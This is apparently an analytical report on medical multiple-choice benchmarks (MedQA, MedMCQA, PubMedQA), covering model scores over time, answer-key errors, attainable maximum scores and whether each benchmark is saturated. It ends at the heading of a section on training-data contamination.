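Qwen 3.5 9B, with 9 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, yet its MedQA score is more than five points above GPT-4-base's. Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same size but 20 months older, scored 24 points lower than Qwen 3.5 9B. Reasoning probably explains part of the difference. On the same full set of questions, Qwen 3.5 9B processed 17.6 million tokens, counting prompts and answers, while Llama 3.1 8B processed 5.2 million. The two models also learned from different data, so the token counts don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

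The small model compares less well on MedMCQA, where it trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by almost ten points. Longer reasoning can connect facts a model has stored, but it cannot supply a missing drug name or anatomical detail, and a small model has less room to store such facts.

Voting across models gained little. Twelve of the models voting on every item scored 88.0% over all four benchmarks, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best committee of four reached 89.4%, but Nananukul and Kejriwal could identify it only after seeing the results. Strong models now tend to miss the same questions, and weaker models can outvote a strong one that is right.

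### The strongest models of late 2026

The fourteen models do not include the strongest ones available by December 2026, so the top scores in the table are not an upper limit. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* reports MedQA scores for newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 95.1%, all at their low reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 of the 1,273 questions correctly and cost about 86 US cents per thousand questions.

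Newer models have not moved ahead on PubMedQA. The *Sage-Med* model scored 81.0%, higher than all twelve models in its main comparison. One of the twelve, the November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Sol, scored lower on PubMedQA even though it averaged 71.5% over 45 medical benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the best earlier medical model.

In April 2026, the *Text evaluation on MedMCQA* list on Wizwand, a website that collects published results, gave 86.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 85.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both scores are above the 83.8% that Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models reached and below the 90% human-expert score. The test conditions clearly differed from those in the table above, because the list gives MedGemma 27B 70.2%, almost ten points below its score there. If the stricter conditions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by a similar amount, it would have passed 90% under the table's conditions,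 but the list doesn't show whether they did.

In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. The best reached an AUROC of 0.99 on MedQA. AUROC is different from accuracy. It measures how well the probabilities separate right options from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, one of the models they tested, answers 89.1% of the MedQA test items correctly.

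### Scores by year

All MedQA scores in this table are for four-option questions. MedMCQA scores are for questions from the development set unless marked otherwise. A dash means the sources discussed here give no comparable score.

| Year | Model and method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BioBERT, staged training | – | – | 68.1 | Fine-tuned on PubMedQA |
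| 2020 | BioBERT-Large with textbook search | 36.7 | – | – | Fine-tuned on MedQA |
| 2022 | PubMedBERT with PubMed search | – | 43 (test: 47) | – | Fine-tuned on MedMCQA |
| 2022 | BioLinkBERT | 44.6 | – | 72.2 | Fine-tuned on each benchmark |
| 2022 | Codex, 100 votes | 60.2 | 59.7 (test: 62.7) | 78.2 | Five solved examples |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6 | 57.6 | 79.0 | Best of several prompting methods |
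| 2023 | GPT-4 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 75.2 | Five solved examples, one answer |
| 2023 | GPT-4-base | 86.1 | 73.7 | 80.4 | As above; unreleased version |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5 | 72.3 | 81.8 | Best of several methods; separate variant for MedQA |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2 | 79.1 | 82.0 | Examples chosen from training items; five votes |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1 | – | – | Web search |
| 2024 | o1 | 96.5 | – | – | 2,000 random items, not the test set |
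| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 86.1 | – | Two testers; MedQA items as for o1 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 1,000 MedMCQA items; one answer |
| 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 96.9 | – | – | One answer; repeat requests only after failures |

The table by Liévin and colleagues gives different PubMedQA figures for two of the 2023 models, 81.2% for GPT-4 and 77.4% for Med-PaLM 2. Nananukul and Kejriwal repeat these figures. Singhal and colleagues, who built Med-PaLM 2, report 81.8% for it. On their figure, the best of the fourteen models in 2026 answered one fewer question correctly than Med-PaLM 2 did in 2023.

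### Why MedQA rose by 58 points and PubMedQA by 14

Between the first published results and Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the best score rose from 36.7% to 94.7% on MedQA and from 68.1% to 81.6% on PubMedQA. Part of the contrast is simple arithmetic, since PubMedQA started much closer to 100%. The share of the original errors that later models eliminated is a fairer measure:

- On MedQA, errors fell from 63.3% to 5.3%, a reduction of 92%.
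- On the MedMCQA development items, they fell from 57% to 16.2%, a reduction of 72%.
- On PubMedQA, they fell from 31.9% to 18.4%, a reduction of 42%.

If PubMedQA errors had also fallen by 92%, the best score would be about 97%. PubMedQA's high starting score therefore explains only some of the difference.

MedQA scores probably rose more than PubMedQA scores because MedQA depends on medical knowledge and multi-step reasoning, the abilities that improved most. PubMedQA supplies the evidence in the abstract, which even a weak model can use. Llama 3.1 8B is 27 points behind the best model on MedQA but less than 4 behind on PubMedQA. Across the six developers, the larger model beat the smaller one by an average of 8.8 points on MedQA and 1.3 on PubMedQA.

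Step-by-step reasoning has also been less useful on PubMedQA. With early models it lowered scores, by 13 points for InstructGPT and five for Med-PaLM 2. The labels record only what a study found, so a model that reasons about sample size or study design may answer "maybe" when the correct label is "yes" or "no".

The answer key probably accounts for the rest of the gap. PubMedQA's two annotators initially disagreed on more than a fifth of the test items. When an abstract without its conclusion supports more than one reading, even a better model can't reliably predict the recorded label. Singhal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that label noise caused most of the remaining errors by strong models.

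Memorization may also have contributed to the rise in MedQA scores, because the questions have been on public websites since before 2020 and current models train on much of the web. It could account for part of the last few points. It less plausibly explains the jump from Codex to GPT-4, since both trained on large collections of web text gathered after the questions were public.

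## Errors in the answer keys and the highest attainable score

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9% on MedQA, so its answers differed from the answer key on 40 of the 1,273 test items. The key may be wrong on some of them. All three benchmarks contain items that a well-informed doctor could fail because the recorded answer is wrong or the question is unanswerable as printed. These items limit the score that knowledge alone can earn, and the limit matters more as models approach it.

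### What goes wrong with an item

The simplest error is an answer key that marks the wrong option as correct. Pal and colleagues print an example from MedMCQA, apparently without noticing the error. The question asks which amino acid the body breaks down to produce xanthurenic acid. The correct answer is tryptophan, which is one of the options, but the key gives tyrosine. PubMedBERT also chose tyrosine, so the paper lists the item among the model's correct predictions.

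Other items have damaged options. A second MedMCQA question in the same appendix asks for the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis (Chagas disease), a parasitic infection. Option A is miltefosine, options B, C and D all read "Amphotericin", and the key is D. The standard drugs are benznidazole and nifurtimox, so option D probably named one of them before an error in copying or cleaning. A doctor who knows the treatment won't find it among the options, and one who decides on amphotericin has a one in three chance of picking the option marked correct. The item still passed the team's check for exactly four options.

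Some questions have two defensible answers. Most MedQA items ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which that is. In one item that Nananukul and Kejriwal reproduce, the keyed answer is to check the patient's pulse, but all twelve of their main models chose to assess the patient and call for help.

Other questions depend on a figure or laboratory result that the dataset leaves out. Medical students who screened questions from several benchmarks for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) rejected a MedQA item about a 60-year-old man with a rare skin condition because the missing figure was essential to the diagnosis. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, took 531 clinical texts built from MedQA questions and dropped 48 of them (9%) for referring to a missing figure. This is not an error rate for MedQA, because the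 531 texts are a selected group and a reader can often answer without the figure.

An answer can also go out of date. MedMCQA's development items come from examinations going back to 2001, and its test items from ones going back to 1991. In 2010 the American Heart Association moved chest compressions ahead of opening the airway, so a 2005 question about the order of resuscitation steps may now have a different correct answer.

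### Eighteen doctors check the MedQA test set

The best evidence on MedQA comes from the Med-Gemini team. Saab and colleagues had 18 primary care physicians in the United States review the whole test set. At least three of them rated each question independently, taking a little over four minutes per question on average. Each doctor went through these steps:

1. The doctor read the question and its four options, then selected every option that would answer it, or none.
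2. The doctor reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it would change the answer.
3. Only then did the doctor see the recorded answer, with a chance to revise their own.

The order matters because a doctor who has seen the key may find reasons to accept it. The team counted a label error when a doctor's final answer left out the recorded option, and called a question ambiguous when it included more than one option.

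To combine the ratings, the team drew a committee of three for each question, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. When a fault needed a unanimous vote, the committees found that:

- 3.8% of the questions had missing information;
- 2.9% probably had a wrong key;
- 0.7% were ambiguous.

If no question has more than one fault, the total is 7.4%, or about 94 of the 1,273 items.

A committee's vote could be unanimous even when the doctors who rated the question disagreed, because the same doctor could fill more than one seat. If only one of three doctors found fault with a question, that doctor would fill all three seats in 1 of 27 draws. If two of the three found fault, the committee would unanimously find fault in 8 of 27 draws. The percentages therefore include some questions on which the doctors were split.

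Removing the questions with missing information or wrong keys raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to just 91.8%. The increase is small because the model had matched the key on most of the removed questions. If they made up 6.7% of the test, its accuracy on them was

(91.1% − 93.3% × 91.8%) / 6.7% ≈ 81%

Wrong answer keys affected the score most. Removing questions with missing information or more than one good answer made no significant difference. When the team discarded questions by majority vote instead of unanimous vote, it removed up to 20.9% of them, and the score rose to 92.9%.

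The doctors often disagreed with one another. Their chosen answers overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. Some may have recognised a better answer once they saw it, and others may have deferred to the question bank. To the extent that they deferred, the 2.9% figure is too low. But they were generalists answering questions from every specialty and had not been told to look anything up, so they may also have rejected some correct keys. They disagreed more on the questions that Med-Gemini missed, where their answers overlapped by 36% before they saw the key and about 54% afterwards.

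### From an error rate to a maximum score

Let e be the share of items that are faulty, and let g be the probability that a knowledgeable test-taker matches the key on a faulty item anyway. Imagine someone who knows everything the examination could ask. This person gets every sound item right, which earns a share 1 − e of the marks, and gets a share g of the faulty ones. The expected score is

attainable maximum = (1 − e) + e × g

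The value of g depends on the kind of fault. If the key is wrong and the right answer is among the options, g is 0, because the expert picks the right answer and loses the point. If a photograph is missing but the written history is enough to suggest the diagnosis, g may be close to 1. The table applies the formula to the doctors' figures for MedQA and gives the maximum in per cent.

| Faults counted | e | g = 0 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.8 |
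|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys only | 2.9% | 97.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| All three faults | 7.4% | 92.6 | 94.5 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

Models have scored above 1 − e for some time, though it is sometimes treated as a ceiling. With all three faults counted, it is 92.6%, and *MedXpertQA* (2025), which introduces a harder medical test, lists o1 at 96.0% on MedQA. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 items, so if 94 are faulty, it matched the key on at least 54 of the faulty items (57%).

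A model can match the key on a faulty item in several ways. The wording and the other options often indicate which answer the question writer wanted, even when the evidence for it is missing. The item and its recorded answer may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the model could reproduce even a wrong key. And some of the items may not be faulty, since the doctors could have been mistaken about them.

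Wrong keys are the most informative, because knowledge should not help a model match them. The doctors judged 2.9% of the keys wrong, which is about 37 items. If GPT-6.1 Sol matched none of those keys, it missed only three other items on the test. It seems more likely that it matched some of the wrong keys, or that some of the 37 keys are actually right.

### PubMedQA's estimate of 1%

A footnote explains how Jin and colleagues arrived at their estimate that as few as 1% of PubMedQA's labels are wrong. They took roughly half the product of the two annotators' error rates. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

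1. The annotator who did not see the conclusions missed the key on 22% of the items, and the annotator who did see them missed it on 9.6%.
2. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 22% × 9.6% = 2.1% of the items.
3. Someone who gets an item wrong has two wrong labels to choose from, so two mistaken annotators will pick the same one about half the time. Their agreement then makes the mistake the answer key, with no discussion.

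The result is

½ × 0.22 × 0.096 = 0.0106, or about 1%

It is doubtful that the two annotators made errors independently. An abstract that confuses one careful reader is likely to confuse another, especially when the right label is "maybe", because choosing that label requires judging whether a finding is mixed or merely qualified. Both annotators had a macro-F1 about six points below their accuracy, which suggests that they did worse on the rarer labels.

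Suppose, for example, that 20% of the items are hard, and that one annotator gets 70% of those and 10% of the rest wrong, while the other gets 40% and 2% wrong. Their overall error rates are still 22% and 9.6%, but the share of items on which both are wrong rises from 2.1% to 5.8%. Half of that is 2.9%, almost three times the original estimate. Half may also be too low, because if an abstract reports a mostly positive result with one exception, two readers who miss the "maybe" will probably both answer "yes".

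The error rates of 22% and 9.6% are also too low for this calculation. Jin and colleagues measured them against the final key, so a mistake that both annotators made counted as correct for both. The rates therefore leave out the errors that the calculation is meant to estimate.

Finally, the estimate assumes that every discussion ended with the right label. If the annotators settled one in twenty of their 110 to 158 initial disagreements wrongly, the error rate would rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. Jin and colleagues wrote that it "could be as low as 1%", which makes more sense as an optimistic limit than as a measured rate.

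Later evidence also points to problems with the labels, though less directly. *Med-V1* (2026) introduces two small models that judge whether a source supports a claim. One of its test sets consists of PubMedQA items rewritten as claims. Two annotators examined 200 apparent errors by the models across several datasets. They attributed 68% of one model's errors and 71% of the other's to poor claims or to answers that were acceptable on a closer look. Those percentages can't be applied to PubMedQA itself, because its items were among those with the most genuine model errors, and because rewriting a question as a claim can introduce faults.

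### Items that all twelve models missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for suspect items by collecting every item that all twelve of their main models got wrong. They found 107 among the 3,076 they tested. Five came from MedBullets. The table shows the other 102, with the total number of errors by Qwen 3.7 Plus, their best model, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Items tested | Missed by all twelve models | Missed by Qwen 3.7 Plus |
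|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 12 (0.9%) | 68 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 162 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | 92 |

On 94 of the 107 items, at least eight models chose the same answer, and it was not the one in the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal read through the items and found three common situations:

- Some MedMCQA options contain garbled text. One option about the cusps of a child's molar reads "All buccal cusp are fo same size> all lingual cusp are of same size". Ten of the twelve models agreed on a different option from the key.
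- In some items, the most natural reading of the question leads to the models' answer. One PubMedQA title asks whether the Barthel index "alone" is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".
- Some PubMedQA items depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One title asks whether an ultrasound count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. The key is "maybe", and all twelve models answered "yes". Under PubMedQA's labelling rules, "maybe" would be right if the count did better than only one of the two.

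This much agreement is unlikely to be chance. If each model had picked at random among the wrong answers, eight or more would have agreed on about 6% of the four-option items and about 39% of the PubMedQA items, which have only two wrong labels each. That would produce around 20 such items in total, far fewer than 94. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence on PubMedQA than on the other benchmarks, although unanimous cases like the two above are still very unlikely by chance.

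Models' mistakes are correlated. Many test-takers choose the same tempting wrong option, and models trained on much of the same web text can learn the same false claim. No clinician judged the 107 items, and Nananukul and Kejriwal describe them as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

They also conclude that these items put the highest attainable score about 3.5 points below 100% across the four benchmarks. This estimate is rough at best, because a later model may correctly answer a difficult but sound item that all twelve models missed. A faulty item, meanwhile, is not counted if even one model matches its key, which is likely with twelve models. On MedQA, the doctors' figure implies about 37 wrong keys, but only 12 items were missed by all twelve models. If those 37 keys really are wrong, at least 25 of them must each have matched some model's answer.

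For PubMedQA, the 42 items suggest a maximum score of about 91.6%. The annotator who could read the researchers' own conclusions matched the key on 90.4% of items, which supports this estimate. The best model scored 81.6%, about ten points below the estimated maximum. On this evidence, faulty or unpredictable labels explain about half of its errors, and the other half are on items that at least one other model got right.

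This report has no relabelling study for MedMCQA like the one for MedQA. The 48 MedMCQA items suggest a maximum score of about 95%, well above the 83.8% that the best models scored in this comparison.

### A language model audits the keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released after the ones they tested, check 612 keys: those for the 107 items that every model missed, the 445 on which their four leading models disagreed, and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. Claude received the items in mixed order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined each of the 136 keys that Claude had faulted. The criticisms of 125 keys survived this review.

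| Items | Checked | Faulted after review | Wrong | Outdated | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers judged only 22 of the 125 keys to be plainly wrong. For most of the others, the question was unclear or a second answer was just as good, so correcting the answer key would fix only a small part of the problem.

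The 125 items are 4.1% of the 3,076. For comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The 4.1% could be too low, since most of the items went unchecked, and finding no faults in 60 solved items is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5% among solved items generally. It could also be too high, because the auditor is a language model and may share the tested models' mistakes. In 45 of the 94 items where eight or more models agreed, the complaint stood and the reviewer gave the same answer as the models. The reviewer and the models could all have been right, or could all have learned the same error.

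These keys have had little human review. An independent expert, a licensed veterinarian, checked 50 of the automatic grader's verdicts and thought that two of the answer keys looked wrong. Half of the 50 were answers the grader had rejected, so the sample is not representative.

Removing all 125 items raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The only change in the ranking was that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.8%, moved 0.3 points ahead.

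## What saturation means and which benchmarks have reached it

Even with a perfect answer key, these benchmarks would struggle to rank the best models, because the top scores are now so close together. The four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison have overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark. A benchmark that no longer separates the strongest models is saturated, but people use the word for at least four conditions:

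- Scores are close to 100%.
- Scores are close to the attainable maximum, which is below 100% when some answer keys are wrong.
- Scores are above a human figure.
- The leading models' scores are within sampling error of one another.

### How the conditions come apart

Suppose two models score 99.0% and 99.5% on a test of 10,000 items, and people average 99.9%. Both models are close to 100%, but neither has reached the human figure, and the half-point gap between them is about twice the sampling margin. A score this high is normally also close to the attainable maximum, unless the model has memorized the answer key. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that memorized it could score 99% when knowledge alone would earn about 90%.

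A model can also be close to the highest attainable score while still far from 100%. If incorrect labels limit scores on a test to 85%, a model that scores 84% has almost no room to improve, even though the next-best model may be ten points behind and a careful doctor may still do better.

A benchmark can remain useful long after models pass the human score. GPT-4 with Medprompt passed the human score of 87% on MedQA in November 2023, and the best score has risen by almost seven points since then.

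Models can also be impossible to rank because they all score badly. In 2020 the best neural network scored 36.7% on MedQA and a search program scored 36.1%, a gap well within sampling error.

### Saturated or stagnated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its leading models are statistically alike and their scores are approaching its ceiling. If the models are alike but their scores are not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can recover when a new kind of model arrives, as MedQA did after 2020. They exclude human scores from the definition because these are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can exceed them and still differ from one another.

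To measure how close the leaders are, the study takes the first and fifth scores on a benchmark, s₁ and s₅, and the number of items, n:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between first and fifth place relative to an allowance for sampling error. S, the saturation index, approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. The study counts an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of its 60 benchmarks reached that level.

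The index has two weaknesses. It uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so it cannot be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation. It also divides by the square root of n, where the usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few huge test sets from dominating their results, but on MedQA it makes the sampling error look six times larger than it is. The table applies both versions to Nananukul and Kejriwal's five best scores on each benchmark.

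| Benchmark | First and fifth scores (%) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 94.7 and 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA | 83.8 and 80.8 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| PubMedQA | 81.6 and 78.4 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

All three benchmarks are highly saturated under the published formula, but none is when the calculation uses the real number of items. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change in their own data, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% remained in the same category.

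MedQA is the least saturated of the three in both columns, although evaluators call it saturated most often. This is partly because the five models used here do not include the strongest available, and the fifth scores almost three points below the first. On Vals AI's MedQA ranking, where the top five models are within half a point of each other, the published formula gives 0.99.

### The verdict on each benchmark

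The index is too fragile to determine which benchmarks are saturated, so the table below uses the four conditions directly. Its scores are the highest from the earlier comparisons, which used different test setups.

| Condition | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | Yes (96.9%) | No (86.1%) | No (about 82%) |
| Close to the attainable maximum | Yes | No, about 9 points below | No, about 10 points below |
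| Above the human-expert score | Yes | Not in these results | Yes, but within sampling error |
| Leaders within sampling error | Mostly | On 1,000 items, yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Saturated | Not saturated | Stagnated |

### MedQA: the leaders are two or three items apart

GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.9% is well above the human-expert score and within the range of estimates for the highest attainable score, 92.6% to 99.4%. Further gains would be small and hard to interpret, since a higher score might only mean that a model had matched more of the incorrect answer keys.

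Vals AI has archived its MedQA ranking and no longer runs the test on new models. In the final version, from April 2026, OpenAI's o1 leads with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The gap between first and third is 0.15 percentage points, which would be about two questions on the official test set of 1,273.

Vals AI used 2,000 MedQA questions, however, so the gap would be about three questions. Scores on 2,000 questions move in steps of 0.05 points, so they could not produce the published 96.52%. That figure must average more answers, perhaps from repeated runs or from the altered versions of the questions that contain racial stereotypes.

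With 2,000 questions, the sampling margin on the difference between two models' scores at this level is a little over one point, and twelve models are within that margin of first place. One of them is o1, which appeared in December 2024 and was still ahead of GPT 5 and GPT 5.4 sixteen months later. It is much more likely that the test could no longer measure progress on medical questions than that OpenAI's models made none in that time.

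Vals AI says it stopped because almost all recent models score over 95%, but its own table doesn't support this. Only 13 of the 95 entries are above 95%, and recent models such as GLM 5 (94.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.1%) are not among them. A better reason for stopping is that the top scores are so close together.

MedQA can still distinguish between some strong models. In the October 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5, slightly more than the sampling margin of 1.5 points. Both ran at a low reasoning setting, so the gap may be weak evidence of which model is better at higher reasoning settings.

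Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling on a valid benchmark mean that models can do the task it tests. MedQA tests whether models can choose among four answers to an exam-style question, and the best models can now do that very reliably.

### PubMedQA: a plateau at 82%

PubMedQA stopped distinguishing between the leading models at a much lower score. The best result was 82.0% in 2023 and 81.6% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison.

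PubMedQA also separates strong models from weak ones poorly. In the 2026 comparison, Qwen 3.7 Plus had or shared the highest score on all three benchmarks. Judged by overall scores, its lead exceeded sampling error against ten of the other thirteen models on MedQA, nine on MedMCQA and only three on PubMedQA. One of those three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 76.0%, lower than the 77.8% scored by Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion.

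On PubMedQA's official leaderboard, Flan-PaLM (540 billion parameters) scores 79.0% and MediSwift-XL (1.2 billion) scores 76.8%. That difference is also within sampling error.

Methods that usually raise scores have little effect on PubMedQA. Warner and colleagues ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved results on all but two benchmarks in their suite, and PubMedQA was one of those two. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, a vote among all twelve main models reached 82.2%, barely above the best single model.

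Scores have plateaued, but the plateau may not be permanent, because the best score is still well below the estimated maximum. A model that learned how the annotators used "maybe" might gain several points, though that gain would be hard to attribute to better medical reasoning.

### MedMCQA: room to improve

MedMCQA scores could also rise further. In the 2026 comparison, even a vote among the six larger models reached only 85.3%, almost ten points below the estimated maximum.

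That comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, some of which may have passed the human-expert score of 90%. No data support the 90% figure, so passing it would not show that the benchmark was saturated. Scores clustered near 95% would be much better evidence of saturation.

The leading models are also hard to separate on MedMCQA, but mainly because testers use so few of the items. Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled 1,000 of the 4,183 development items to match an earlier evaluation. With 1,000 items, the sampling margin of error on the difference between two leading models is about 3.3 points, and the top five models are within 3 points of each other. Using all 4,183 items would cut the margin to about 1.6 points, small enough to confirm a two-point lead.

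Akhtar and colleagues likewise found that benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, although their formula partly guarantees this because it includes the number of items. They found no benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about whether MedMCQA's hidden test answers could keep it useful for longer.

### Which items still separate models

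Nananukul and Kejriwal also counted how many of their twelve main models solved each item. All twelve solved 1,448 of the 3,076 items (47.1%), and all twelve missed 107 (3.5%). That leaves 1,521 items that some models solved and others missed.

| Benchmark | Solved by all twelve | Missed by all twelve | Solved by some |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 668 (52%) | 12 (1%) | 593 (47%) |
| MedMCQA | 395 (40%) | 48 (5%) | 557 (56%) |
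| PubMedQA | 286 (57%) | 42 (8%) | 172 (34%) |
| MedBullets | 99 (33%) | 5 (2%) | 199 (66%) |

Only the items in the last column carry information about differences between these models. An item that every model solves adds one to every total, and an item that every model misses adds nothing to any of them. For two models, let a be the number of items that only the first solves, and b the number that only the second solves. Then

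difference in accuracy = (a − b) / n

standard error = √( a + b − (a − b)²/n ) / n

Suppose that on MedQA's 1,273 items, a is 30 and b is 20. The first model leads by 0.8 points, with a margin of 1.1, so the lead could be due to chance. If b were 10, the lead would be 1.6 points, with a margin of 1.0, and would count as a real difference. In either case, the other 1,200 or so items don't help decide which model is better.

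Other fields have the same problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in tests of potentially dangerous biological knowledge are no longer informative, while a remaining group still separates models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the information that an item gives about a test-taker's ability is

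information = p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is greatest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so one item at even odds is worth about 25 that the model is almost certain to solve.

The share of uninformative items depends on which models are tested. Llama 3.1 8B got 67.5% of the MedQA items right, so the share solved by all twelve models could not have been higher than that. Without the weaker models, it would exceed 67.5%. Not counting the items that all twelve models missed, the four leading models gave different answers on only 445 items, so at most 14.5% of the items can affect the order of those four. The answer-key audit faulted 60 of these 445 items, or more than one in eight.

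### Why evaluators disagree

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only MedQA is saturated, because its best score has risen far above the expert figure, while MedMCQA's is still below it and PubMedQA's has hardly moved since 2023. This argument is sound for MedMCQA but weaker for PubMedQA, because a flat top score with the leaders tied is a sign that the benchmark has stopped measuring progress.

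The same three verdicts appear in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, which collects item-by-item results from 270 benchmarks and gives some of them a saturation status. The status is "Yes" for *MedHELM MedQA* and "No" for *MedHELM MedMCQA* and *MedHELM PubMedQA*. Each entry includes results from the same 13 models, but none states a rule for assigning the status. All three labels are right if the rule is based on closeness to 100%, but PubMedQA's is doubtful if the rule is based on whether the benchmark can separate the leading models.

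Warner and colleagues describe MultiMedQA, a Google collection that includes all three benchmarks, as mostly saturated because it consists largely of knowledge questions that the best models have mastered. They also object that such questions don't resemble clinical tasks like writing a treatment plan. Even so, they kept all three benchmarks in their own suite.

Across all the models tested, the average score was 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA, which put both in the middle tier of difficulty. Average scores were over 80% on the easiest benchmarks in the suite and about 24% on the hardest. Many of the models were small, so a test on which the leading models scored near the maximum was still difficult for the rest.

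Keeping a saturated benchmark in a suite can distort the overall ranking, depending on how the suite combines results. Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the number of rivals it beats, plus half the number it ties, divided by the total number of rivals. Beating a rival by 0.1 points on the benchmark therefore counts as much as beating it by 20. When the leading models' scores are within sampling error of one another, which model wins is close to random.

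The suite then weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of items. PubMedQA has 500 items and MedMCQA has about 4,180, but PubMedQA's weight is three-quarters of MedMCQA's (6.2 against 8.3). PubMedQA therefore affects the final ranking considerably, even though it separates models least well. Averaging over many other benchmarks reduces this effect.

### Reasons to keep using them

The strongest reason to keep using these benchmarks is that many people have to choose among small models. Hospitals, for example, often can't send patient data to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own computers. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the six smaller models scored from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA, while the six larger ones were within 5.9 points of each other. On MedMCQA, the range was 23.4 points for the smaller models and 4.4 for the larger ones. Vals AI's table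 shows similar differences, with GPT 4.1 Nano at 68.2% and GPT 5 Nano at 93.3%. PubMedQA is much less useful for choosing a small model, since the six smaller models scored within 6 points of each other.

A tie can also help a buyer avoid paying for a more expensive model that offers no measurable benefit on that kind of question. GPT 5 Mini scored 96.1% on Vals AI's version of MedQA, less than half a point below o1, at one-sixtieth of the price for input text and one-thirtieth for output.

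Developers can use the benchmarks as regression checks, which test whether a change has damaged a model. For example, storing a model's parameters with fewer bits saves memory but can make the model less accurate. When Warner and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 30B-A3B, 8-bit versions lost very little accuracy, but a 4-bit version did slightly worse on most benchmarks. A fall on MedQA from 95% to 93% would be larger than sampling error, so it would be worth investigating. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the change might have damaged an ability that MedQA doesn't test.

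The tests are also cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent 16 cents running all 3,076 items with Llama 3.1 8B, 84 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $8.89 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A simple program can mark the answers, but their tests with free-text answers needed another language model as a judge, which cost about $105 across all the models.

Warner and colleagues also suggest using the three benchmarks for reinforcement learning, since all of them have training items with answers and a model can be rewarded for matching those answers. This can improve a model, but it conflicts with the benchmarks' other uses because it also teaches the style of the questions and the conventions behind the labels. A model trained this way may outscore an equally knowledgeable one that was not, so its score is a less reliable guide to how it would do on medical questions from other sources.

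## Whether models have seen the questions before

Some developers deliberately train models on the benchmarks' training items, but a model can also be trained on test items by accident, because much of its training text comes from the web, where the items are easy to find. Researchers call training data contaminated if it contains benchmark items or close copies of them.

### How items get into training data

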